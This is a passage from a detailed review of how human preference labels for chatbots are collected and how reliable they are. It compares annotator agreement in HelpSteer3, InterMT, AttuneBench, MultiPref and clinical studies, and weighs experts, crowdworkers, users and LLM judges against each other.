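| All | 40,476 | – | – | 0.890 |

They attribute the high agreement to strict recruitment and quality control, and to filtering, but they don't report kappa before filtering, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The near-identical figures for the general and specialist pools are also uninformative, because filtering leaves little room for the pools to differ.

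Even the improvement over the older dataset is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues compare HelpSteer3's 0.890 with 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, but the HelpSteer3 figure includes pairs whose ratings average 0, and the 2024 paper reports 0.878 only for the data without them. The 2024 figure that includes those pairs appears to be 0.843.

### Two vendors, two shapes

The merged labels differ by vendor. In the three parts that Scale AI handled, they cluster around −2 and 2, so one reply is usually clearly better. In the multilingual part, which Translated handled, the most common label is 0.

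Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations. Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give firmer judgements. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may be easier because they come from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations users had shared by April 2023, when people asked less of chatbots. Easier prompts make it harder for one model to do much better than another.

Neither explanation is enough alone. Scale AI also supplied the labels for HelpSteer2-Preference, which peak at 0. The programming prompts also come from ShareGPT, and their labels cluster at −2 and 2. Some combination of vendor, prompts and revised guidelines is probably responsible, but the published data can't be used to separate their effects.

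This matters when preference strength is used in training. If annotators at Translated write 1 where those at Scale AI would write 2, the same difference in quality counts twice as much in English as in Korean. The peak at 0 also means that a larger share of the multilingual pairs is not used to train the reward model.

### Noise or conflict?

NVIDIA argues for filtering out pairs that split the annotators because nobody can confidently estimate the right answer for them. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues say a wide split may mean that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important. These two causes call for opposite treatment. If an annotator missed the warfarin, that label is an error and the data are better without it. But annotators may also notice everything and still disagree about whether a short answer or a thorough one is better, and deleting the pair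 then discards real information about the replies.

When two annotators give preference scores of −2 and 3, their separate ratings can help show whether one of them made a mistake or they weighed the criteria differently. Suppose the first annotator gave Reply A a 5 for correctness and the second gave it a 2. They disagree about how correct the reply is, and one of them has probably overlooked something. If both gave it a 2 for correctness and a 5 for clarity but still chose different replies, they saw the same strengths and weaknesses and weighed them differently. Collecting several criteria makes this comparison possible, but it requires each annotator's ratings, and NVIDIA at first released only merged ones.

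Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, later released individual annotations for HelpSteer2, including pairs that NVIDIA had excluded for high disagreement. They inferred each annotator's preference from the gap between the two helpfulness scores. These inferred preferences had a kappa of 0.389 and diverged on 24% of pairs. They read a sample of the diverging pairs and traced most of the disagreement to taste or unclear requests. Errors contributed to the disagreement in about a quarter of the sampled pairs.

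If that is right, the filter removes more real differences of opinion than mistakes. But the researchers who classified the causes agreed with one another only moderately (kappa of 0.58 on the HelpSteer2 sample). They also left out pairs on which everyone's preference was slight, so their result applies mainly to the widely spread pairs and much less to the larger group that average 0. The guidelines reserve "slightly better" for differences that are minor or "a matter of personal preference", so many pairs in that larger group may be real conflicts that nobody felt strongly about.

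The ratings are also noisy, more so on some criteria than on others. *Poolwise* (2026) measures how well one HelpSteer2 annotator's ratings match those of the others, and reports 0.63 for correctness and 0.62 for helpfulness, but only 0.44 for verbosity, 0.31 for complexity and 0.26 for coherence. So when two replies are equally correct, the next criterion in the order of priority is coherence, on which annotators agree least. Agreement on coherence may be low partly because most replies were rated near the top of the scale. The average in the released data was 3.64 out of a maximum of 4, and when nearly every reply gets top marks, small slips make up much of the variation.

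Careless reading is another possible source of disagreement. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked annotators' reading through their mouse movements. Annotators tended to skip the later part of a reply, especially if they went on to reject it. Skipping saves time, but an annotator could miss a warning in the last paragraph. In this study, skipping wasn't associated with more disagreement, though re-reading was associated with more agreement.

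Another option is to keep split votes as proportions instead of deleting them. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains on the share of annotators who chose each reply. The pair labelled −1, −1 and 1 would then stay in the data with one-third support for Reply 2, and NVIDIA's example of −3, −1, 2 and 3 would count as an even split. The proportions don't show why annotators disagreed, since support would be one-third whether the dissenter valued clarity more than the others did or never read the first message.

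## What do many turns change for the annotator?

Longer conversations give annotators more to read before they can judge anything, and annotators can miss the first message, a mistake that isn't possible when there is only one turn. With several turns, dataset designers must also decide whether annotators should judge the latest reply, every reply, or the conversation as a whole.

### Three units of judgement

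HelpSteer3's annotators judge only the last reply. This allows a direct comparison of the two warfarin replies, because both follow the same history, but it provides no information about turns 2 to 4 or what happens next. For example, if the user answers Reply A with "great, I'll take two now", that response is not recorded.

The conversation history is also partly artificial, because NVIDIA had other models regenerate the earlier assistant turns. If a user wrote "shorter, please" in turn 3, the annotator never sees the reply that the user was complaining about, and the regenerated reply in its place may already be short.

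Rating every turn shows where a conversation went wrong. The warfarin chatbot might score 3, 3, 3, 3 and 0 on a 0 to 3 scale for use of the earlier conversation, so the failure is at turn 5. But the average of 2.4 still looks respectable, and the annotator has to make five judgements instead of one.

An annotator who judges the whole conversation can give the forgotten drug as much weight as it deserves. They can also credit a recovery, for example if the chatbot remembers the warfarin in turn 6 and withdraws its advice. But a low score for the conversation doesn't identify the reply that caused it, so a training method has to spread the penalty across all the replies.

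### Rating turns and conversations together

In *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds of judgement. Their dataset, InterMT, has 32,459 human preference annotations of conversations that mix text and images. For example, a user might ask for a drawing of a vase and then ask the chatbot to move the vase.

No person took part in the conversations. Chen and colleagues started from 15,604 opening questions, most of them adapted from public datasets. A language model instructed to act like "a curious and thoughtful human" wrote the follow-up questions, and other models answered, using tools to create, edit or find images. At each turn the system drafted ten follow-up questions and kept one to three, then drafted at least ten replies to each and kept two to four. If it kept two questions and three replies to each, three turns would produce 6³ = 216 conversations from one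 opening question. About 52,600 conversations remained after pruning, and 42% of them had five or more turns.

Annotators scored each turn on four criteria and then the whole conversation on five:

| Level | Criterion | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | Image–text consistency | The text describes the images accurately |
| Turn | Visual quality | The images look natural, without distortions |
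| Turn | Contextual coherence | The reply follows from the conversation and doesn't contradict it |
| Turn | Text quality | The writing is clear, correct and free of repetition |
| Conversation | Context awareness | The chatbot retains and uses what came earlier |
| Conversation | Helpfulness and completeness | The user ends up with everything they asked for |
| Conversation | Crucial step recognition | The chatbot takes the necessary steps in a sensible order |
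| Conversation | Image–text consistency | Text and images match throughout |
| Conversation | Style coherence | The images share a style and subject |

The scales run from 0 to 3, except that style coherence can drop to −1 if the task needed images and the chatbot produced none. There is no safety criterion.

Contextual coherence is mostly about contradiction, while context awareness also covers lost information. An annotator who applies these definitions literally could therefore give each of the five turns in the warfarin conversation a 3 for coherence but the whole conversation a 1 for awareness.

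Thirty full-time crowdworkers did the scoring through the company AIJet Data. They earned about $8.56 to $10.23 an hour, compared with Beijing's minimum wage of $3.66. Chen and colleagues describe the results as expert annotations, but the workers' expertise was in labelling images and text. The guidelines let them set aside questions beyond their knowledge, such as those on advanced programming or finance. A professional quality-control team reviewed the annotations and sent back those with low consistency. The researchers also audited 20% of the data.

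Annotators agreed on 83–86% of turn-level ratings and 81–84% of conversation-level ones, depending on the criterion, so whole conversations were only slightly harder to agree on. These percentages are not corrected for chance, and sending back inconsistent annotations may have raised them. Annotators also wrote reasons, critiques and suggestions for some ratings. Chen and colleagues say this raised agreement by 5–10 percentage points, but the three criteria for which they report figures improved by only 1.7 to 4.6 points.

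Ratings on some criteria were strongly correlated, with a correlation of up to 0.81 between image–text consistency and visual quality. Chen and colleagues conclude that people need to see each image clearly before they can judge how well it fits the text. That is plausible, but a bad picture could simply lower both scores. Among the conversation-level criteria, helpfulness correlated strongly with context awareness and with image–text consistency. Chen and colleagues also found conversations in which the chatbot drifted from what the user wanted and left out important steps, which turn-level ratings alone would have missed because the individual turns scored well.

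### LLM judges on the same conversations

Chen and colleagues gave the same job to six language models from early 2025 or before, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns and markedly less often on whole conversations. Chen and colleagues advise against replacing human annotators until AI feedback has been shown to be reliable.

When the judges gave scores without explanations, they matched the human score on 64% of turn-level ratings and 53% of conversation-level ones, averaged over the six models. Almost all of this drop comes from one criterion, image–text consistency across the conversation, on which they matched people only 11% of the time. Picking one of the four scores at random would have matched 25% of the time, so people and models were probably applying that criterion differently. On the other four conversation-level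 criteria, the judges matched people 63% of the time.

A judge can also match a high share of human scores just because most of those scores are the same. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched 83% of the human scores for text quality, but the correlation between its scores and the human ones was only 0.17. The average correlation was 0.21 for turns and 0.13 for conversations, which is better evidence that these models found whole conversations harder to judge. When the models had to pick the better of two turns or two conversations, their accuracy averaged 50–55% at both levels, little better than chance. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures are a poor guide to what LLM judges can do now.

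### Training on turns or on conversations

Chen and colleagues also trained reward models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on the human labels. One version learned from turns. It received a shared history $z$ and two candidate replies, $y_w$ and $y_l$, much like the warfarin pair. The other version learned from whole conversations, $c_w$ and $c_l$, which began with the same question $x_1$ and diverged from the first reply onwards. Both versions used the Bradley–Terry loss and differed only in what they compared:

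$$\text{turns: } r(z, y_w) - r(z, y_l) \qquad\quad \text{conversations: } r(x_1, c_w) - r(x_1, c_l)$$

Training on turns worked better, possibly because two conversations differ in more than the chatbot's replies. The simulated user may ask different follow-up questions in each, so the label partly reflects the course of the conversation.

Models trained on preferences at one level could also predict preferences at the other, though predicting turn-level preferences from conversation-level training was easier than the reverse. Chen and colleagues suggest that preferences about a whole conversation reflect a user's stable aims, while preferences about a turn depend on the moment. But the annotation procedure probably helped in both directions, because the two sets of labels were not independent. The same people scored every turn first and then based their conversation scores on those ratings.

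A third experiment trained models on the first few turns and tested them on later ones. Training on more turns improved the predictions, although the benefit shrank for turns further ahead. Each group had the same amount of data and computation, so the improvement came from training on longer conversations. Reward models' performance on much longer histories is a separate problem.

### Participants who judge their own conversations

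InterMT's annotators had to guess what an imaginary user wanted, whereas *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) had users annotate their own conversations. Eleven American adults held 200 conversations with chatbots and annotated them in the same sitting. The benchmark tests how well language models understand and respond to people's emotions.

Each participant got a random topic from a list of 50, such as debt, siblings or dating, and talked to one of eight undisclosed models for at least five exchanges. They rated their mood on 20 emotions before and after the conversation, and could mark any message where their mood changed. Then they went back through it turn by turn.

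At each turn, participants answered at least ten yes-or-no questions from a set of 36. They answered each question twice, first for what the chatbot did (*observed behaviour*) and then for what they would have liked it to do (*preferred behaviour*). For example, someone who only wanted to vent might answer "Did the model try to guide or direct you?" with yes for observed behaviour and no for preferred behaviour. HelpSteer3's scales for length and difficulty lack this second answer.

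The chatbot then used the participant's preferences to write a second reply, and the participant wrote a third, which could draw on either of the first two. Finally, the participant compared all three in pairs, both overall and on specific questions such as which reply felt more supportive.

Lubrano and colleagues tested how well eleven other language models could predict these annotations. The rankings changed sharply from one measure to the next, as these five models show:

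| Model | Choosing the preferred reply | Preferred behaviour | Emotions (0–1) | Composite (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.6% (1st) | 76.7% (11th) | 0.255 (8th) | 53.6 (3rd) |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.8% (5th) | 82.1% (2nd) | 0.261 (6th) | 53.7 (2nd) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.3% (8th) | 81.8% (3rd) | 0.278 (1st) | 52.9 (5th) |
| Mistral Large | 51.7% (6th) | 82.7% (1st) | 0.227 (11th) | 51.8 (8th) |
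| Qwen 2.5 72B | 45.0% (11th) | 81.7% (4th) | 0.257 (7th) | 52.2 (7th) |

The model that best predicted which reply a participant would choose was the worst at predicting the preferred behaviours. The two skills were almost unrelated across individual conversations (correlation −0.10). The composite score does not show this difference because all eleven models score within 4.2 points of one another.

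One explanation is that many of the yes-or-no questions have an answer almost anybody would prefer. Few people want a chatbot to use an inappropriate tone, for example, so a model can do well by predicting what people usually like. Choosing between three replies depends more on the individual's preferences. Detecting human writing may also help a model choose, since the participant wrote one of the three.

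The conversations were short, with a median of six exchanges and a maximum of eleven. Lubrano and colleagues attribute this to the workload, because every extra turn meant another round of questions, comparisons and writing. Each conversation was expected to take 30 to 90 minutes. Annotators earned $20 an hour plus a $50 bonus for every ten accepted conversations, or roughly $15–35 per conversation. Even in conversations this short, the models' accuracy on observed behaviour fell from 86.6% in the first third to 83.2% in the last.

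Eleven participants is also a very small sample. Three of them supplied 128 of the 200 conversations, and all eleven were native English speakers in the United States. The main result holds up fairly well, since one of the two Claude Opus models was best at predicting the preferred reply for seven of the eleven participants. Findings about subgroups are much weaker. Models tracked emotions less accurately for participants with mental health diagnoses (0.202 against 0.310), but only five people had a diagnosis, and the difference could come from other things about them.

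### The participant and the outside reader

Most preference data come from people who read somebody else's conversation. To see how much such readers miss, Lubrano and colleagues asked three outside readers to predict the participants' answers for seven of the conversations. The readers picked the participant's preferred reply in 50%, 63% and 72% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. They did better on preferred behaviours, at 74–81%. They also agreed little with each other about which reply was better, with kappas between −0.02 and 0.23.

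The readers did worst at identifying what the participant had wanted from the conversation, such as advice or a chance to vent. Their answers overlapped with the participants' by only 7–19%. The best language model reached 71% on the full set of conversations, so the text must have contained some evidence of the goals. The readers may have ticked too few options.

One reader happened to have been the participant in one of the seven conversations. Weeks later, this person made the same choice between replies only 60% of the time and gave a different rating for how well the chatbot had met their needs. This is only one conversation, but it suggests that participants' answers are noisy too.

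Participants may also be unable to judge whether a reply is safe or correct. The warfarin user knows better than anyone that they wanted a short, clear answer, but they asked because they didn't know whether ibuprofen is safe, so they might happily choose Reply A. The participant's view should usually count for more than a stranger's on tone or helpful direction, but a knowledgeable outsider is the better judge of safety and correctness, as long as they read the first message.

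### Where the conversations come from

Simulated conversations like InterMT's are cheap, and developers can produce as many branches as they need without exposing anyone's private life. But the simulated user has no real ailment or prescription, and a model playing a thoughtful human may explain itself more fully than a real person who mentions a drug once and moves on.

Volunteers bring real concerns and can give proper consent. Lubrano and colleagues told participants how they would use the data, encouraged them to change identifying details, and checked every conversation for any real ones that remained. The conversations were still less natural than in ordinary use, because participants had assigned topics, may have held back on sensitive ones, and sometimes described past events as if they were happening now.

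Logs of real use come closest to what people ask. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and to rate and critique the replies. Some of the work aimed to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably have no idea this happens.

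Constantin (2026) noted in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that reviewers can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for before and where they may live. OpenAI warns that its privacy filter can miss unusual identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. Anthropic told 404 Media, which broke the story, that it uses human review for users who have switched the setting on, and that it removes account identifiers first. Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats.

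404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users about human reviewers. OpenAI didn't answer before publication, but afterwards pointed to a help page. In a September 2025 case about other organisations, the EU's Court of Justice held that whoever collects personal data must inform people before passing it on, even if the recipient can't identify them. Constantin argues that OpenAI was therefore required to tell users about the reviewers when it collected their conversations.

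Privacy conflicts with contextual awareness here because a reviewer must see the user's history to judge whether a reply used it well, and the details that matter are often personal. If a filter deleted "I take warfarin" as health information, even a careful reviewer would see nothing wrong with Reply A. Long conversations make this worse because details that are harmless on their own, such as a job, a town and an illness, may together identify someone.

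### Learning from the user's next message

Users in chat logs also judge responses without being asked, by thanking the chatbot, correcting it or telling it to try again. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turned these reactions into preference pairs, using 148,715 multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT logs.

Shi and colleagues first had GPT-4 label users' messages with nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude or praise, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as requests for revision or complaints about errors. GPT-4's agreement with human annotators had a kappa of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, which the researchers describe as similar to human performance. Dissatisfaction was over three times as common as satisfaction, with 27,711 messages against 8,186. Only about 13% of the conversations contained either.

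Next, GPT-4 summarised what the user seemed to want, for example a shorter and more direct answer. In one version of the dataset, the rejected reply is the one that had annoyed the user, and the preferred reply is a new one that GPT-4 wrote to fit the summary. In the other version, the model in training wrote both replies, one with the summary and one without it. The full dataset has 20,281 samples.

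The user never saw the preferred reply in either version, and in the second version never saw the rejected one. A complaint is good evidence that a reply failed, but the claim that the new reply is better depends on GPT-4's interpretation. In a check of 500 samples, GPT-4 often failed to favour the new replies until it received the summarised preferences as a checklist. With the checklist, it judged that over 70% of GPT-4's new replies fitted the user's wishes, compared with about half of those from smaller models. Shi and colleagues then removed the smaller models' pairs that failed this test.

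Models trained on the data improved on standard benchmarks and on Shi and colleagues' own evaluation. That evaluation is a less independent test than the benchmarks because it uses preferences extracted in the same way as the training data.

Follow-up messages are well suited to showing that the assistant forgot something, provided the user notices. "But I told you I'm on warfarin" would mark Reply A as a failure more clearly than most annotators could. But a user who has also forgotten about the warfarin, or never knew of the risk, might write "Thanks, that's really clear," which the system would count as satisfaction. If the same user had received Reply B and asked for something shorter, the system would have labelled the safe reply as the rejected one.

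## Do experts give better labels than crowdworkers?

A knowledgeable outsider should be a better judge of safety than the user who asked the question, but papers use the word "expert" for several kinds of people:

| Source of expertise | Example | What it should add |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate degree in the subject | MultiPref's expert pool | Noticing factual errors and omissions |
| Work experience | HelpSteer3's programming annotators | Knowing what works in practice |
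| Professional licence | The clinicians who worked for Beikzadeh and colleagues | Judging risk and the limits of safe advice |
| Practice or training in labelling | InterMT's full-time crowdworkers | Applying the criteria consistently |

Domain knowledge and careful reading can't substitute for each other. A pharmacist who skips turn 1 of the warfarin conversation will miss the danger in Reply A. A careful crowdworker who reads every turn may miss it too, because nothing prompts them to check whether the two drugs interact.

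### Agreement and correctness

Agreement among experts shows only that they apply similar standards, so it is a poor test of whether their labels are right. A group can settle on the same wrong answer, and some questions have two defensible answers over which experts can differ.

Annotators can agree with one another and still give labels that aren't useful, as happened with SummEval, a collection of 1,600 news summaries. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan (2026) reanalysed the ratings in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* and found that each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were responding to something in common. Yet their average ratings had almost no correlation with the experts' (0.01 to 0.07, depending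 on the criterion).

Sixteen systems each summarised the same 100 articles. Differences between the systems explained 18–34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, which is what chance would produce. Differences between the source articles explained 11–16% of the variation in the crowd's ratings, which is more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers seem to have reacted to something that all sixteen summaries of an article shared, which doesn't help in choosing the best summary.

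The experts' high agreement is also due in large part to procedure. They rated in two rounds and saw one another's scores before the second. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, was 0.41 in the first round, lower than the crowd's 0.49, and rose to 0.71 in the second. Because the two pools followed different procedures, Narayanan draws no conclusion about the skill of either.

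### Two pools on the same replies

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) provides the most direct comparison for chatbot replies. It reanalyses MultiPref, in which two experts (graduates) and two crowdworkers labelled each pair of replies, drawn from six models. The two experts on a pair gave different labels 50.1% of the time, although the dataset's creators had assumed that people within one pool don't vary.

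That differs from coin-tossing because there are three possible labels: A, B and tie. If one expert calls a tie and the other slightly prefers A, that counts as a disagreement. If experts call ties independently, at the 26% rate that *ResponseRank* reports for all annotators, exactly one of the two would call a tie on about 38% of pairs. Both experts probably tend to call ties on the same pairs, which would make the real share lower, but many of the disagreements are still likely to be mild.

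Zhang and colleagues used the same stricter definition of disagreement as for HelpSteer2, which requires that annotators pick different winners and that at least one has more than a slight preference. About 39% of MultiPref pairs still met this definition, and kappa across annotators was 0.268. In a sample of these pairs, length contributed to 38% of the disagreements, while errors contributed to only 14%.

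With two people per pool, a split vote leaves no majority, so Jha's main analysis uses only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The two pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs. They named opposite winners on 9.2%, and one pool called a tie on the other 14.4%.

Other ways of handling split votes give very different figures:

| Treatment of split votes | Different labels | Opposite winners | Models that change rank |
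|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the pair | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Count the vote as a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Choose A, then B, then tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Choose B, then tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Choose A, then tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

The 2.5% and the 9.2% describe the same pairs, about 265 of them, as a share of the whole dataset and of the unanimous part. The 29.8% results largely from the rule used to calculate it. B is the more common label by 1.78 to 1, but the rule labels a pair A whenever either annotator chose A, so it produces many A labels that the other pool can contradict.

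Jha calls 9.2% a floor, since the comparisons on which each pool agrees internally are probably the easier ones. But the figure doesn't isolate what expertise adds, because any two pairs of people will sometimes reach opposite verdicts. MultiPref has only two crowdworkers per item, so it can't show how often two pairs of crowdworkers would do so. There is also no answer key to show which pool was right when their verdicts differ. Finally, the analysis uses overall preferences, whereas a degree should help most in judging truthfulness.

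Jha's other comparison suggests that ordinary disagreement may explain much of the difference between experts' and crowdworkers' labels. It uses MT-Bench, a set of two-turn test questions whose human judgements come partly from the benchmark's own authors and partly from recruited experts. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the groups gave different labels on 30.5% and chose opposite winners on 8.5%. Both groups have some claim to expertise, yet they chose opposite winners almost as often as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers did. However, the sample is small, and the 8.5% represents only about 21 comparisons.

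### Why the model rankings didn't change

Developers also use these labels to rank models. In each dataset, Jha got the same ranking of the six models from the experts' labels as from the crowd's. One reason is that reversals in opposite directions cancel out when a model's results are averaged, and another is luck.

Switching pools in MultiPref moved individual models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. From these shifts, Jha estimates that the gap between two models changes with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the probability that two neighbours $g$ points apart swap places is

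$$P(\text{swap}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{g}{2.6}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The closest two models were 0.8 points apart, so they had a 38% chance of swapping, and happened not to. When Jha redrew the sample of pairs at random many times, at least one model changed rank in 28% of the draws.

Adding models on the same scale makes the gaps between them smaller. Ten models spread evenly over the same range would be 2.2 points apart. Each of the nine neighbouring pairs would have about a 20% chance of swapping, and the chance of at least one swap would be 86%. For twenty models, it would be over 99.9%. The estimate assumes that the choice of pool affects each model independently, and Jha had only six models to check it against. It also counts a single swap between neighbours as a change, so a long leaderboard would probably change in places rather than completely.

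Jha argues that a stable ranking should not reassure anyone who uses the labels individually, as in training a reward model, but did not test this for reward models. Random reversals may partly cancel out in reward model training too, because the model learns from thousands of pairs, but consistent differences between the pools, such as one pool's preference for longer replies, would not cancel out.

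### Which pool do LLM judges resemble?

Jha tested three open LLMs as judges, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family. They compared replies from a sample of 2,500 MultiPref pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. All three agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points.

These figures cover only the pairs on which a judge chose the same response in both orders. The judges reversed their choice on 24–45% of pairs when the order changed, a much bigger effect than the difference between pools. Jha's planned main analysis, which keeps all the pairs, gives differences of 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, two of which are compatible with zero. Jha first suggested that noise in the judges was distorting the results, but withdrew this explanation because the most consistent judge showed the smallest lean. The judges' own training data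 may have come mostly from crowdworkers, but nobody has checked this.

On SummEval the result is the opposite, and the difference is much larger. Narayanan found that a Qwen judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowd's. Larger judges agreed more with the experts but no more with the crowd. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two judges also agreed more with experts than with crowdworkers on every criterion except fluency. The crowd's most common score was 4 on all four criteria, while the experts' most common score varied by criterion.

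LLM judges do not consistently agree more with experts than with crowdworkers, or the reverse. Reporting that a judge "agrees with humans 70% of the time" therefore means little without specifying which group provided the labels.

### When clinicians disagree

Licensed clinicians often disagree about chatbot replies, even though a licence should matter most in medicine and psychotherapy. In a study by Beikzadeh and colleagues, six licensed clinicians compared two chatbots' replies to 100 patient posts without knowing which chatbot had written which reply. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators), was 0.184 for safety and 0.048 for overall preference.

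Ties and skew help keep these figures low. The clinicians could choose either reply or a tie, and a tie against a win counts in kappa as a full disagreement. They also usually preferred the same chatbot, which Beikzadeh and colleagues had trained on therapeutic criteria. If 65% of the verdicts favour that chatbot, 25% favour the other and 10% are ties, chance agreement is 0.65² + 0.25² + 0.10² = 49.5%. Two clinicians who agree on 52% of the questions then have a kappa of only 0.05. If the three verdicts were equally common, the same 52% would give a kappa of 0.28, which is still poor, so skew doesn't fully explain the low figures.

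A more lenient test leaves out ties and compares each clinician with the majority of the other five. The average clinician matched that majority on 80.0% of questions for safety and 65.5% for overall preference. The LLM judge, a majority vote of GPT-5 playing 50 different patients, matched the clinicians' majority on 71.6% for safety and 70.3% for overall preference.

On overall preference, the judge chose the trained chatbot every time, so its 70.3% only reflects how often the clinicians preferred that chatbot. This is why it can score higher than the average clinician while Cohen's kappa between judge and clinicians is zero. Beikzadeh and colleagues point to Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to skew and much higher. But no measure of agreement can show that a judge would recognise a better reply from the other chatbot if it never chose one. On safety, where the judge's choices did vary,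 clinicians were closer to the consensus than the judge was.

Crowdworkers on Prolific also preferred the trained chatbot on all seven criteria. As in Jha's rankings, changing the annotator pool didn't change which model won overall.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) examines why clinicians disagree. After a joint 90-minute practice session, three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies about mental health on eight criteria. Their intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. They disagreed more about replies to suicidal users than about replies concerning ADHD.

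Agreement was lowest on boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply acknowledges the limits of a chatbot. In an interview, one psychiatrist said they gave high marks only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. They gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5. Another psychiatrist was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both standards are reasonable, but averaging the two psychiatrists' scores produces a score that reflects neither standard.

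Some of this disagreement would disappear in preference pairs, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same reply. Jafari and colleagues also had only three raters, and none rated a reply twice, so we don't know how consistently each rater would score the same reply.

Missing information can make experts disagree too. In *Roleplaying with Structure* (Vu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), two therapists compared replies to a parent whose adult daughter had asked for space. One reply asked what being "involved" meant to the parent. The other explained that the daughter had a right to distance and suggested finding a balance.

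One therapist chose the question because a therapist should explore a client's motives before offering answers. The other chose the direct reply because a client who has trouble respecting boundaries may need to hear about them plainly. This therapist would probably have chosen the question if they had known more about the parent's beliefs. Neither had overlooked anything in the replies. A longer conversation might have supplied the missing information, and contextual awareness would then have helped to settle the choice.

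In a separate task, the therapists scored 35 simulated therapy sessions, and their scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.45. Vu and colleagues note that their experts came from different schools of therapy.

### Experts, crowdworkers and users on empathy

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, provide the best comparison by criterion. Three communication experts and a varying number of crowdworkers rated 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. Across 21 criteria, the median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between experts and crowdworkers, but the gap depended heavily on the criterion:

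| Criterion | Kappa between two experts | Kappa between experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Expressing warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Relevance | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Fluency | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The right-hand column slightly favours crowdworkers because it compares them with the experts' median rating, which is more stable than a single expert's. Even so, crowdworkers did about as well as experts on warmth, relevance and fluency. They did much worse at recognising a dismissive reply. In 48% of the conversations that experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter had validated the person's feelings or shown understanding, while no two experts disagreed in this way.

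The crowdworkers who rated warmth had an hour of training, but this didn't bring them up to the experts' level on everything. As with warmth, they kept up with the experts on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the person's experience (0.37 against 0.29). But they fell well short on whether it tried to explore that experience (0.51 against 0.76), which experts found easy to judge. Kumar and colleagues averaged several crowdworkers' ratings for other conversations, but this didn't close the gap either. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers assessed how well chatbots support users' control over their own decisions, and they didn't agree closely. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.32 between each person and the average of the others, compared with 0.58 between OpenAI's o3 and the human average. When the researchers inspected disagreements, they tended to side with o3 and suspected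 that crowdworkers lacked subject knowledge or time.

Experts did not outperform crowdworkers on every criterion in Kumar and colleagues' data. For one set of conversations, the people who had asked for support also rated how the replies made them feel. On six of nine criteria, such as feeling understood, the crowd agreed with those ratings more closely than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. This may be partly an accident, because the crowd and the support seekers both tended to give high scores. But an expert's training in what a supportive reply should contain may not help much in judging whether a user felt understood.

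### Where expertise is worth its price

Beikzadeh and colleagues paid their clinicians $300 an hour, while SummEval's crowdworkers earned about $12 an hour. If judging a pair of responses takes five minutes, each label costs $25 from a clinician and $1 from a crowdworker. Three labels for each of HelpSteer3's 40,476 pairs would cost about $3 million from clinicians and $120,000 from crowdworkers, before any vendor fees. Vu and colleagues limited their expert evaluation to a few dozen dialogues because of the cost and time.

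It makes sense to choose annotators by criterion instead of using one pool for everything. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking models, used a crowd panel for general criteria and expert panels for specialised ones. It also added extra annotators for two very subjective criteria. An LLM judge may be able to do some of the experts' work. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), GPT-4o agreed with experts on the correctness and relevance of clinical answers about as well as experts agreed with one another. The case for using an LLM judge is weaker for the third criterion, communicating risks.

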